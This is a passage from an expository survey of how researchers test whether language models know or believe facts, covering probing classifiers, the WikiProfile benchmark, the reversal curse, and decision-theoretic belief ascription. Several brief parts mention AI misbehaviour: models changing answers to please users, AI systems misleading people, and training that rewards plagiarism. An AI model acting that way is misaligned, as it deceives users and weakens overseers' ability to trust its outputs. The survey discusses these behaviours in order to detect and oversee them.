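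A classifier trained on the model's activations had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid case had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. AUC resembles K but pools all the questions. The model's own preference for "YES" over "NO" had an AUC of 0.89. This preference was always positive, so the model never said "NO", but it was usually stronger for valid conclusions. Counting an answer as "YES" only when the preference exceeded a single fitted threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version with 8 billion weights, the classifier was only slightly better than the preference, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980.

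Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is in the output probabilities. This is a fair criticism of studies that compare a classifier with a model's stated answers. But it does not explain the 40% gap, because K does not depend on the threshold between "YES" and "NO", and the third external function of Gekhman and colleagues already uses output probabilities.

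Perhaps more importantly, when Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the ranking in a model with 4 billion weights almost completely reversed in one arrangement, with an AUC of 0.03. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters when they asked models to judge answers, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Words might have given a better external score and a smaller gap, and rerunning the experiment with words could test this.

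### When the procedure supplies the knowledge

A powerful procedure may find the answer without using the model. The routine that tests 1,597 by division answers correctly within a tiny computing budget, whether or not it has access to a language model's probabilities. Taken literally, the definition in Hongler and colleagues then implies that every language model implicitly knows that 1,597 is prime, even one with random weights. Halpern and Pucella faced the same problem with knowledge algorithms, which can contain a list of the desired answers. A natural fix is to run the algorithm again with an untrained model and count only the questions that it can answer with the trained model but not with the untrained one.

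The definition in Gekhman and colleagues blocks the simplest form of this objection. A scoring function with adjustable weights counts only if nobody used the tested fact to set them. Their study also took several precautions:

- They removed training questions that also appeared in the test. Nobody named in a training question about marriage could be the answer to a test question, because the first marriage question would give away the second.
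- They used a linear classifier, which has far less room than a large network to learn a task by itself.
- They took the wrong answers from the model's own samples. Invented ones would usually be improbable, and the classifier might learn to recognise improbable text instead of errors.
- They trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer. Otherwise, the classifier might learn to tell whether the model knows an answer at all, which does not help to rank different answers to the same question.

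The last two precautions address possible risks, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether these would have affected their results.

The classifier's computing power must be limited, much like a knowledge algorithm's. Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that a model's activations cannot contain more information about something than the text that produced them. Anyone with enough computing power can work out whether "1,597 is prime" is true from the sentence alone, so finding that some classifier can get the truth from the activations tells us little. The finding matters if a simple classifier can get the truth from the activations but not from the text.

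Garg measures this by first training classifiers on simple features of the text, such as short runs of letters and words, without using the model. Their score is a floor. The share of the possible improvement that the activations provide is then

(score from activations − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling is the best possible score. Garg applied this to published classifiers that separate true statements from false ones. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the text features alone were 97% to 99% accurate, so high scores from the activations show very little there. The results were much better when the classifiers had to transfer what they learned to a new subject. When Garg trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text features were right 49% of the time, about as good as guessing, while the published classifiers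 were right 97% of the time. With a ceiling of 1, the activations provided (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement.

When models write answers freely, visible features of the text may reveal which answers are correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and tried to predict which were correct from ten such features, including length and format. In one comparison, these features predicted correctness better than the activations did (AUC 0.947 versus 0.818), because wrong answers were often fragments. This problem is probably smaller for Gekhman and colleagues, whose answers were mostly short names, but they compared their classifier with the model's probabilities and not with features of the text. It would be useful to add a floor like Garg's.

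Part of the signal may also come from the question rather than the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or a different one. Overall, the other model's activations worked about as well. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a question that is hard for one is usually hard for another. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations were better by about 5% for factual questions and no better for mathematical ones.

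The ranking definition avoids some of this problem. A question's difficulty is the same for all its candidate answers, so difficulty alone cannot put the correct ones first. But a classifier could still score famous names higher, for example, and another model's activations might reveal which names are famous just as well.

### Four conditions for a belief

Even if the model supplies the information, a classifier may have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain what their four conditions for belief require of an internal representation:

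- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: it fits together, so that confidence in a claim goes with doubt about its denial, and rewording a claim makes little difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

A representation can meet the criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. Coherence lets us treat the model as having roughly one view of the world, and uniformity lets us apply a classifier to claims whose truth we don't know. Use matters because beliefs guide what a believer does.

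Accuracy is not enough to show that a classifier detects truth, because researchers can train classifiers only on claims they can label with confidence. Among such claims, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most people in the West, and a classifier could detect any of these instead. Coherence is not enough either, since the claims that most people in the West believe can also be fairly coherent.

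In their earlier paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method for telling true statements from false ones. The original data contained statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated statements to a dataset of common facts cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some other negated statements. They also tested a method that uses no labels and searches the activations for a pattern in which a claim and its denial are opposites. The patterns it found met this requirement but were barely better than chance at identifying true statements.

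More recent results are more mixed. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, each with its own activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate classifier on each layer. In the fourth to tenth layers of Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers trained on statements about where cities are got almost all the negated versions wrong. A classifier trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both. Classifiers for arithmetic worked only in later layers, and they did worse on new tasks as statements took more steps to check. One classifier's failure therefore does not show that a model lacks a general representation of truth, because the classifier may have been trained on the wrong layer.

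The training data can also cause the failure. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A classifier trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but did little better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55) at detecting when a model changed its answer to please a user. A classifier trained on all the types of data together did well on every type. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the truth of a claim and the model's prescribed answer always determine each other in the training data. A classifier then cannot learn which of the two to follow, and may fail on new data even though the truth is still easy to read from the activations.

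These results make uniformity more plausible than it seemed after the failures with negation. The evidence on use is weaker. When Ying and colleagues altered activations along the most general pattern they had found for truth, the model's answers became slightly worse. Altering activations along patterns specific to one subject improved the answers.

The study of hidden knowledge also gives uneven results on the four conditions. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier ranked answers better than the model's output did, and it worked for four kinds of fact, although all four were in its training data. The study used one wording for each question and did not check related facts, so it provides little evidence about coherence. In the most striking cases, the classifier ranks an answer first but the model never gives that answer in 1,000 attempts. The information then has no visible effect on what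 the model says, which counts against belief on the condition of use. It can still count as knowledge if knowledge is defined as what the model can derive, but it gives an observer no reason to attribute a belief to the model.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that meeting all four conditions would still not be enough. People sometimes accept a claim for a purpose without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Such a claim can guide behaviour and fit with other claims just as a belief can. But acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should change with the evidence. A classifier trained on "true" and "false" labels cannot distinguish the two, so Friedman and Duede recommend watching how a system behaves as the stakes and the evidence vary.

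### What a ranking leaves out

K depends only on the order of the scores. In the Volvo example, the classifier gave the two correct answers 0.465 and 0.080, yet K was a perfect 1. If these scores were probabilities, each correct answer would be more likely wrong than right. Squaring every score would reduce these two to about 0.216 and 0.006 and leave K at 1. Under this definition, both sets of scores represent the same knowledge, although using them as probabilities would lead to very different bets.

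The scores also need not be comparable between questions. Suppose a scoring function gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.8 on one question, but gives the right answer 0.2 and the wrong answer 0.1 on another. K is 1 for both questions, although the wrong answer to the first scores far higher than the right answer to the second. The AUC would be below 1 because it pools the questions, but like K it depends only on the order of the scores, so neither can test calibration.

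The classifier's scores in this study may not have been calibrated, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, while wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1 among those it had to rank. If it was well calibrated on the training mix and the answers were otherwise similar, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, would become odds of 9 to 60 under Bayes' rule, which is a probability of about 13%. Correcting all the scores in this way would not change their order, so K would stay the same.

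Researchers could fit such a correction and then check the corrected scores against the facts, but this would test the calibration of the classifier, whose scores may not be the model's credences. Training penalises the classifier for inaccurate probabilities but doesn't change the language model.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that one could add a calibration requirement by using claims that a model cannot reasonably be sure of, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way." A sensible reasoner would give "even" and "odd" about 0.5 each. A scoring function that gave 0.99 to "even" and 0.01 to "odd" would be overconfident, but its K would still be 1 if the number happened to be even.

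## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

In the study of hidden knowledge, a classifier sometimes ranked the right answer first even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. The model may have stored such a fact in training without being able to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looks for such facts using only the text that models write, so its method also works on models whose weights are private. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact that the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact that it cannot recall.

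### One pass to be stored, no failures to be known

They took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training text. For each question q, a model gives eight answers, and another model marks them. The question's grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Answers that are only partly right, or that the marker cannot judge, are left out of both counts. The model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5, which means it is right more often than wrong. The two definitions are then:

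- A model has stored a fact if it passes some question that presents the fact in its original context.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all of a set of questions that ask for the fact without that context, in different wordings and in both directions.

The first definition uses "some" because one correct completion is good evidence that the fact is stored, since a model that had never encountered a hard-to-guess fact would rarely complete it correctly. A failure is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because a model trained to chat may continue the text in another sensible way. The second definition uses "all" because knowledge should not depend on wording. If a model can name a band's bassist but not the bassist's band, it has the information but cannot use it reliably.

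### Ten questions about a Scottish band

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark with ten questions for each fact. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The Wikipedia article mentions Love and Money before Paterson, so a question that asks for Paterson is direct and one that asks for the band is reverse. The numbers of correct answers below are invented, and we assume the other answers are wrong.

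| Question | What the model has to do | Correct out of 8, no thinking | Correct out of 8, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Completion | Continue the article, which stops just before Paterson's name | 7 | – |
| 2. Question in context | Read the same text, but with a question about the bassist at the end | 8 | – |
| 3. Direct | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three | 8 | 8 |
| 4. Direct, everyday wording | The same, but about "the three guys from Friends Again" | 7 | 8 |
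| 5. Reverse | Name the band that Paterson formed with the three | 3 | 7 |
| 6. Reverse, everyday wording | The same, in more casual words | 4 | 6 |
| 7 and 8. Direct, multiple choice | Answer 3 and 4 by choosing from Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| 9 and 10. Reverse, multiple choice | Answer 5 and 6 by choosing from Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue | 8 and 7 | 8 and 8 |

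This model passes question 1, so it has stored the fact. Without thinking, it fails questions 5 and 6 (four out of eight is not more than half), so it does not know the fact. With thinking, it passes questions 3 to 6, so it knows the fact. The test for storage never allows thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. The multiple-choice questions test whether the model recognises the answer, and they don't affect whether the fact counts as stored or known.

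Each fact then has one of five profiles for each model. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models:

| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
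| Inference without storage | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Storage failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

A model could also know a fact without thinking yet fail both tests for storage. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of facts, and Calderon and colleagues attributed it to chance or marking errors.

### Where the strongest models fail

The full study covered 2,150 facts and 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each model answered ten questions per fact, eight times with thinking and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. The strongest models tested had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about 25–33%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

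Larger models mainly store more facts. From the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights to the one with 27 billion, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled rose from 13% to 32%. In Gemini 3 Pro, popular and rare facts differed more in recall than in storage. The model had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

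Part of the gap between storage and knowledge comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would meet the storage definition for 99% of facts and the knowledge definition for only 66%. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, and Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. But the direction of the question matters a great deal. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, GPT-5 would fail to recall about 17% of its stored facts instead of 35%.

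The context might also reveal some answers, since it averages 116 words. This probably doesn't happen often, because the smallest model had the same context and passed for only 14% of facts, but a larger model may be better at guessing. Testing a model on facts that became public after its training would show how often it can guess from context alone.

A recall failure also doesn't show whether the model is mistaken or merely ignorant, since the model could give the same wrong answer eight times or eight different ones. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by sampling 100 answers across 20 wordings of a question. It tests whether the model favours one answer, several or none, and whether the correct answer is among those it favours. Wrong answers are some evidence of a false belief only if the model gives the same one consistently. Neither method involves asking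 the model how confident it is, so neither can test its calibration.

### The reversal curse

If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often fail to make this simple inference about facts from their training. The researchers trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. When the sentences gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

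This also happens with real facts, though to a lesser degree. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It identified celebrities' parents 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the names of the parents it had identified, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. Yet if the prompt contains "A is B", GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A.

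The order of words in the training text seems to be the main cause. In experiments reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), forward and reverse accuracy became almost equal once the training text included both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with 1 billion weights and raised its success on reverse questions from near zero to 50%, so the curse is not a fixed limit of these models.

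When Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models four options to choose from, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

Another explanation requires recall in only one direction. Given the options, a model can recall who formed each band and pick the one that matches. It would then answer the reverse question about Bobby Paterson by going from "Love and Money" to "Bobby Paterson", the order in which the article names them.

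Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence for this explanation. They trained six models on facts about invented celebrities. When the training sentences gave the name first, the models produced the right name from the description only 0.3–3.9% of the time, but chose it from four options 65–78% of the time. When the sentences gave the description first, the models produced the right name 85–94% of the time, but did no better than chance at choosing it from four options. When Lin and colleagues had models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name, which works only if they can recall the description from the name.

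A model that answers in both directions may still store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined small models trained in ways that reduce the reversal curse. In the models' activations, a fact and its reverse were no closer than some pairs of different facts, which suggests that the models had stored two separate entries. The multiple-choice results therefore show that a model can recognise the answer, but not that it has stored the fact in a form it can use in both directions. Checking four candidates is also easier than finding the answer without them.

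### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking helps most where recall without it is weakest. It raised GPT-5's score on stored facts by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. These gains are surprising because recalling a single fact, such as the name of a bassist, shouldn't take several steps of reasoning.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, propose two mechanisms. One is the extra computation from writing more text before the answer, regardless of its content. The other is priming, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier for the model to recall. They tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can run with or without thinking, using two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult factual questions, and their selection from EntityQuestions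 covers the four kinds of fact used in the study of hidden knowledge.

To isolate the effect of extra computation, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. For example, without thinking, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, after a long stretch of filler but not after a single "Let me think."

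To isolate priming, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while thinking. They removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, put the rest in the prompt, and ran the model without thinking. It did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. The facts still helped even after the researchers removed every statement that mentioned the answer. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered correctly with the facts from its thinking, which listed the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler.

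Which of the two mechanisms matters more depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to priming, but they focus on the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers is right. For a single answer, extra computation alone provides most of the gain. The model's accuracy with its own thinking was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, not far above its accuracy with filler, though these two figures leave out a few of the questions.

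Priming is risky because the model may invent the facts it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with invented facts were still right less often. This doesn't prove that the invented facts caused the wrong answers, because an attempt that goes badly for some other reason may produce both.

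Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct raised accuracy to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But the web search that checked these facts brings in outside information, so the improvement does not measure what the model knows by itself.

### Recalled or inferred

When a model gives a right answer after thinking, it may have recalled the fact or inferred it from others. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model that had not stored this fact might still guess it by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk.

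They believe thinking mostly aids recall rather than inference, because it recovers far more stored facts than unstored ones, and only recall requires the fact to be stored. This evidence is suggestive, but a model that has not stored a fact has probably not stored the related facts either, so inference would often fail too. The strongest models also leave few unstored facts to study. GPT-5 had only about 100, of which thinking recovered about 17.

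They also considered whether thinking simply makes answers more varied, which would give the model more chances to be right. In most of the models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent, which variety alone cannot explain. In most of the Gemma 3 models, which think only when the prompt tells them to, thinking made right answers less consistent.

The filler experiment is better evidence for recall because filler contains no premises to reason from, although the model could still combine facts internally without writing them down. Recall and inference can also work together, as in the king of Nepal example. After listing nine kings, the model can infer that the next is the tenth, but it still has to recall his name.

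On a derivability account, recalled and inferred answers both count as known if the procedure allows thinking. The difference still matters to anyone relying on the answer, because an inferred answer can be wrong if any of its premises is false. It also matters to developers, who may need to change how they train a model that cannot recall a stored fact, but need to give the fact to a model that never stored it.

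### Knowledge at a given budget

GPT-5 knows 62% of the facts in WikiProfile without thinking and 84% if it may think, with the same weights. Neither figure is more correct than the other, because a claim that a language model knows a fact is incomplete until we state how much computation the model may use. The same is true of a claim about the program that tests 1,597 by division.

A larger budget does not always help a language model, unlike the division routine, which never loses an answer by doing more divisions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped more as it grew to about 2,000 tokens, then helped less. Models also know some facts without thinking that they no longer know when they think. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) concerns making a model think for longer, which is different from letting it think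 at all, so its title does not contradict the benefits of thinking. A knowledge claim should therefore state the setting that the researchers used, not just an upper limit on tokens.

The budget also includes the number of attempts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correctly answering factual questions without thinking, then tested them on facts that were not in the training. One or two attempts after training often had the same success rate as 16 or 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the models could usually recall the same facts even before this training. The training had mostly led the models to usually give answers that they had previously given only occasionally.

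A right answer among 256 is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. Yang and colleagues tried taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained models, but this hardly improved accuracy. The untrained models know most of these facts if one success in 256 attempts is enough, but not if they must be right more often than wrong. A claim that a model knows a fact therefore has to state whether the model may think, how many attempts it gets, and how many of them must succeed.

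## Ascribing beliefs to a computation from its behaviour

An observer can also look at what a system chooses instead of what it produces on request. This approach combines a method for working out people's credences from their choices with a philosophical view of what a belief is.

### Credences from choices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an everyday example in a 1926 essay. A walker at a crossroads thinks one road is right but isn't sure. He can see someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the shorter the detour he will make to ask.

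Suppose that the wrong road would cost him 40 minutes, and that he would make a detour of up to 10 minutes to ask, but no longer. A 10-minute detour then costs him as much as he expects to lose by not asking. If p is his credence that he has the right road,

10 = (1 − p) × 40

so p is 0.75. The walker never states a probability. We infer it from the longest detour he would accept.

This calculation assumes that he cares only about time and that losing 40 minutes is exactly four times as bad as losing 10. Ramsey showed how to measure such values from choices too. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and is indifferent between having tea and letting a fair coin decide between coffee and water. Then the value of tea to her is halfway between the values of coffee and water. More comparisons like this give a scale of values, and her choices between bets then reveal her credences.

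In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences between possible actions obey certain rules, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by credence. One rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem is only about choices, so it applies to programs as well as people.

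### The intentional stance

We can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then looking for a good move. This is much easier than tracing the currents in its computer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. That description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

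Dennett holds that any system we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Philosophers call this view interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a recent definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, there is no further question of whether the chess program really believes that its queen is in danger.

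The main alternative is representationalism, which philosophers associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. It holds that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right role in producing behaviour. On this view, a system's behaviour is only evidence of what it believes. A machine that looked up its moves in an enormous table listing a chess program's reply to every possible position would play exactly like the program. An interpretationist has to ascribe the same beliefs to both, while a representationalist can say that only the program has beliefs.

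The same record of choices can support either view, but a representationalist will also want to look inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, expect representationalists to settle the question more easily as a result, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model but have a much more limited record of its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's test for a practical reason. It is about catching AI systems that mislead people, and a system with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. On this approach, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but is not necessary.

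### Whether language models qualify

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out a difficulty for the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written. A model can invent a name for a new thing and keep using it, and that name cannot have got its meaning from earlier human text. A simple explanation would be that the model intends the name to refer to that thing. An interpretationist can accept this explanation, because interpretationism says a model has an intention if ascribing it explains the model's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this standard is low enough that very simple creatures might meet it, and that it does not require consciousness.

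Longer tasks provide better evidence of beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* considers agents built from a language model and a written memory, one of which organises a party. The agent has many conversations during the day, and little connects them except the goal of holding the party. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about coding agents, which divide a task into steps, test their code and change the plan when something fails. It seems natural to say such an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to satisfy the user. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the goals come from the user's prompt, and that an agent without lasting memory starts over each session.

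*AI and World Models* (2026) warns that people instinctively attribute mental states to anything that can hold a conversation, and argues that they are wrong to do so with language models. The warning is a good reason to distrust our first impressions, but it doesn't count against a careful test of whether attributing beliefs and desires to a model predicts its actions better than some simpler hypothesis does.

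*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a language model learns to predict tokens throughout its training, so any beliefs it has are about statistical correlations between tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it. They cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This shows that a model trained only to predict moves can carry information about the board, but whether it has beliefs about the board also depends on how it uses that information.

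Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs to a model. A small change to a prompt can greatly change what the model does, which makes its behaviour hard to explain by one set of beliefs and goals. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often say things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion is risky, because if we can explain every inconsistency as a lie, no behaviour will count as evidence against the beliefs we attribute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. That role may come with its own beliefs.

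Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that anything that works by predicting the next word will have incoherent probabilities, which leave it open to a Dutch book, and circular preferences. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have what it started with and three pence less. Savage's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to such a system. Interpretationism allows some incoherence, since it requires only sufficiently good predictions, and people are not perfectly coherent either. But the less coherent a system's choices are, the less reason we have to think that any single number is its credence.

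Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence does not yet settle whether language models have beliefs and desires. Their conclusion seems right for interpretationism, at least until someone specifies how good predictions based on ascribed beliefs and desires have to be and which alternatives they have to outperform.

### One choice, many explanations

Even a perfectly rational system can be hard to interpret. Suppose a system may take one of two free tickets. The first pays £1 if 1,597 is prime, and the second pays £1 if it is composite. The system takes the first. Here are four explanations:

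| Credence that 1,597 is prime | What the system wants |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | To win the £1 |
| 0.3 | To avoid winning |
| 0.5 | To win, but £1 is worth more to it if 1,597 is prime |
| Any | To take whichever ticket comes first |

A choice depends on beliefs and desires together, so one choice fits many pairs of the two. This is called the identification problem. Further choices rule out some of these pairs. If we swap the order of the tickets, a system that always takes the first one will now take the other ticket. If we offer one ticket that pays £1 and another that pays £2 on the same outcome, a system that wants to avoid winning will take the £1 ticket.

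No bet on 1,597 can rule out the third explanation. Each ticket's appeal depends on the credence multiplied by the value of the prize. If the credence is 0.7 and the prize is worth the same either way, the ratio between the two tickets is 0.7 to 0.3, or 7 to 3. The ratio is also 7 to 3 if the credence is 0.5 but every prize is worth 7/3 times as much when 1,597 is prime. The two systems will therefore make the same choice whatever the prizes are.

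Savage removes this ambiguity by assuming that a prize has the same value whether or not the statement is true. This is reasonable for a small sum of money and a fact about primes, but less reasonable for a bet on whether someone's house will burn down, because £1,000 is worth more to a person who has just lost a house.

Another solution is to assume that we know what the system wants. Suppose that an agent tries to cure as many patients as possible with one of two treatments. We tell it that some doses of treatment 1 are dummies, which cure nobody. If it switches to treatment 0 as soon as more than a third of the doses are dummies, it must believe that treatment 0 works two-thirds as often as a real dose of treatment 1. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalizes this approach. If an agent learns of each change to its environment and always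 responds almost as well as possible, then, under some technical conditions, its choices determine an approximate model of what causes what in the part of the environment that matters to its goal. If the agent's responses are perfect, the model is exact.

The theorem requires us to see how the agent responds to the changes. Bellot and colleagues show what can go wrong if we see it only in its original setting, even if we know its goal and know that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions there. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure affects the outcome. We then want to predict what it will do for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two models of the world fit everything we have seen:

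| Share of good outcomes | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

In the original setting, an AI with either model would choose treatment 1. With the second drug, an AI with the first model would still choose treatment 1, but an AI with the second model would switch to treatment 0. The data narrow the possibilities a little, because they imply that, with the second drug, the AI believes treatment 1 is between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action in a new setting. This condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the original setting.

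*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers an algorithm that recovers an agent's model from its behaviour with limited error. The algorithm assumes that the agent's behaviour is highly consistent with the model, but not that the agent acts optimally. The paper also warns that the reasoning may be circular, because if we assume that an agent adapts well to every change in what causes what, we have in effect assumed that it has a model of causes. That assumption may help us find out what the agent believes, but it cannot be evidence that the agent has beliefs. Some tests on language models avoid assuming any particular goal.

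### Christiano's ways of ascribing beliefs

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, took a different approach in 2019. He wanted an overseer for AI systems that would be at least as well informed as the system under any reasonable interpretation of it, so he did not try to find the one correct set of beliefs.

People need such an overseer when they train a system by rating its work. Suppose a system writes a story by copying from an obscure book. An overseer who has never seen the book may rate the story highly, and the training will then reward plagiarism. An overseer that knew everything the system knew would recognise the copying. Christiano hoped to build such overseers from large teams of people who divide hard questions into easier ones, or from debates between AI systems with a human judge.

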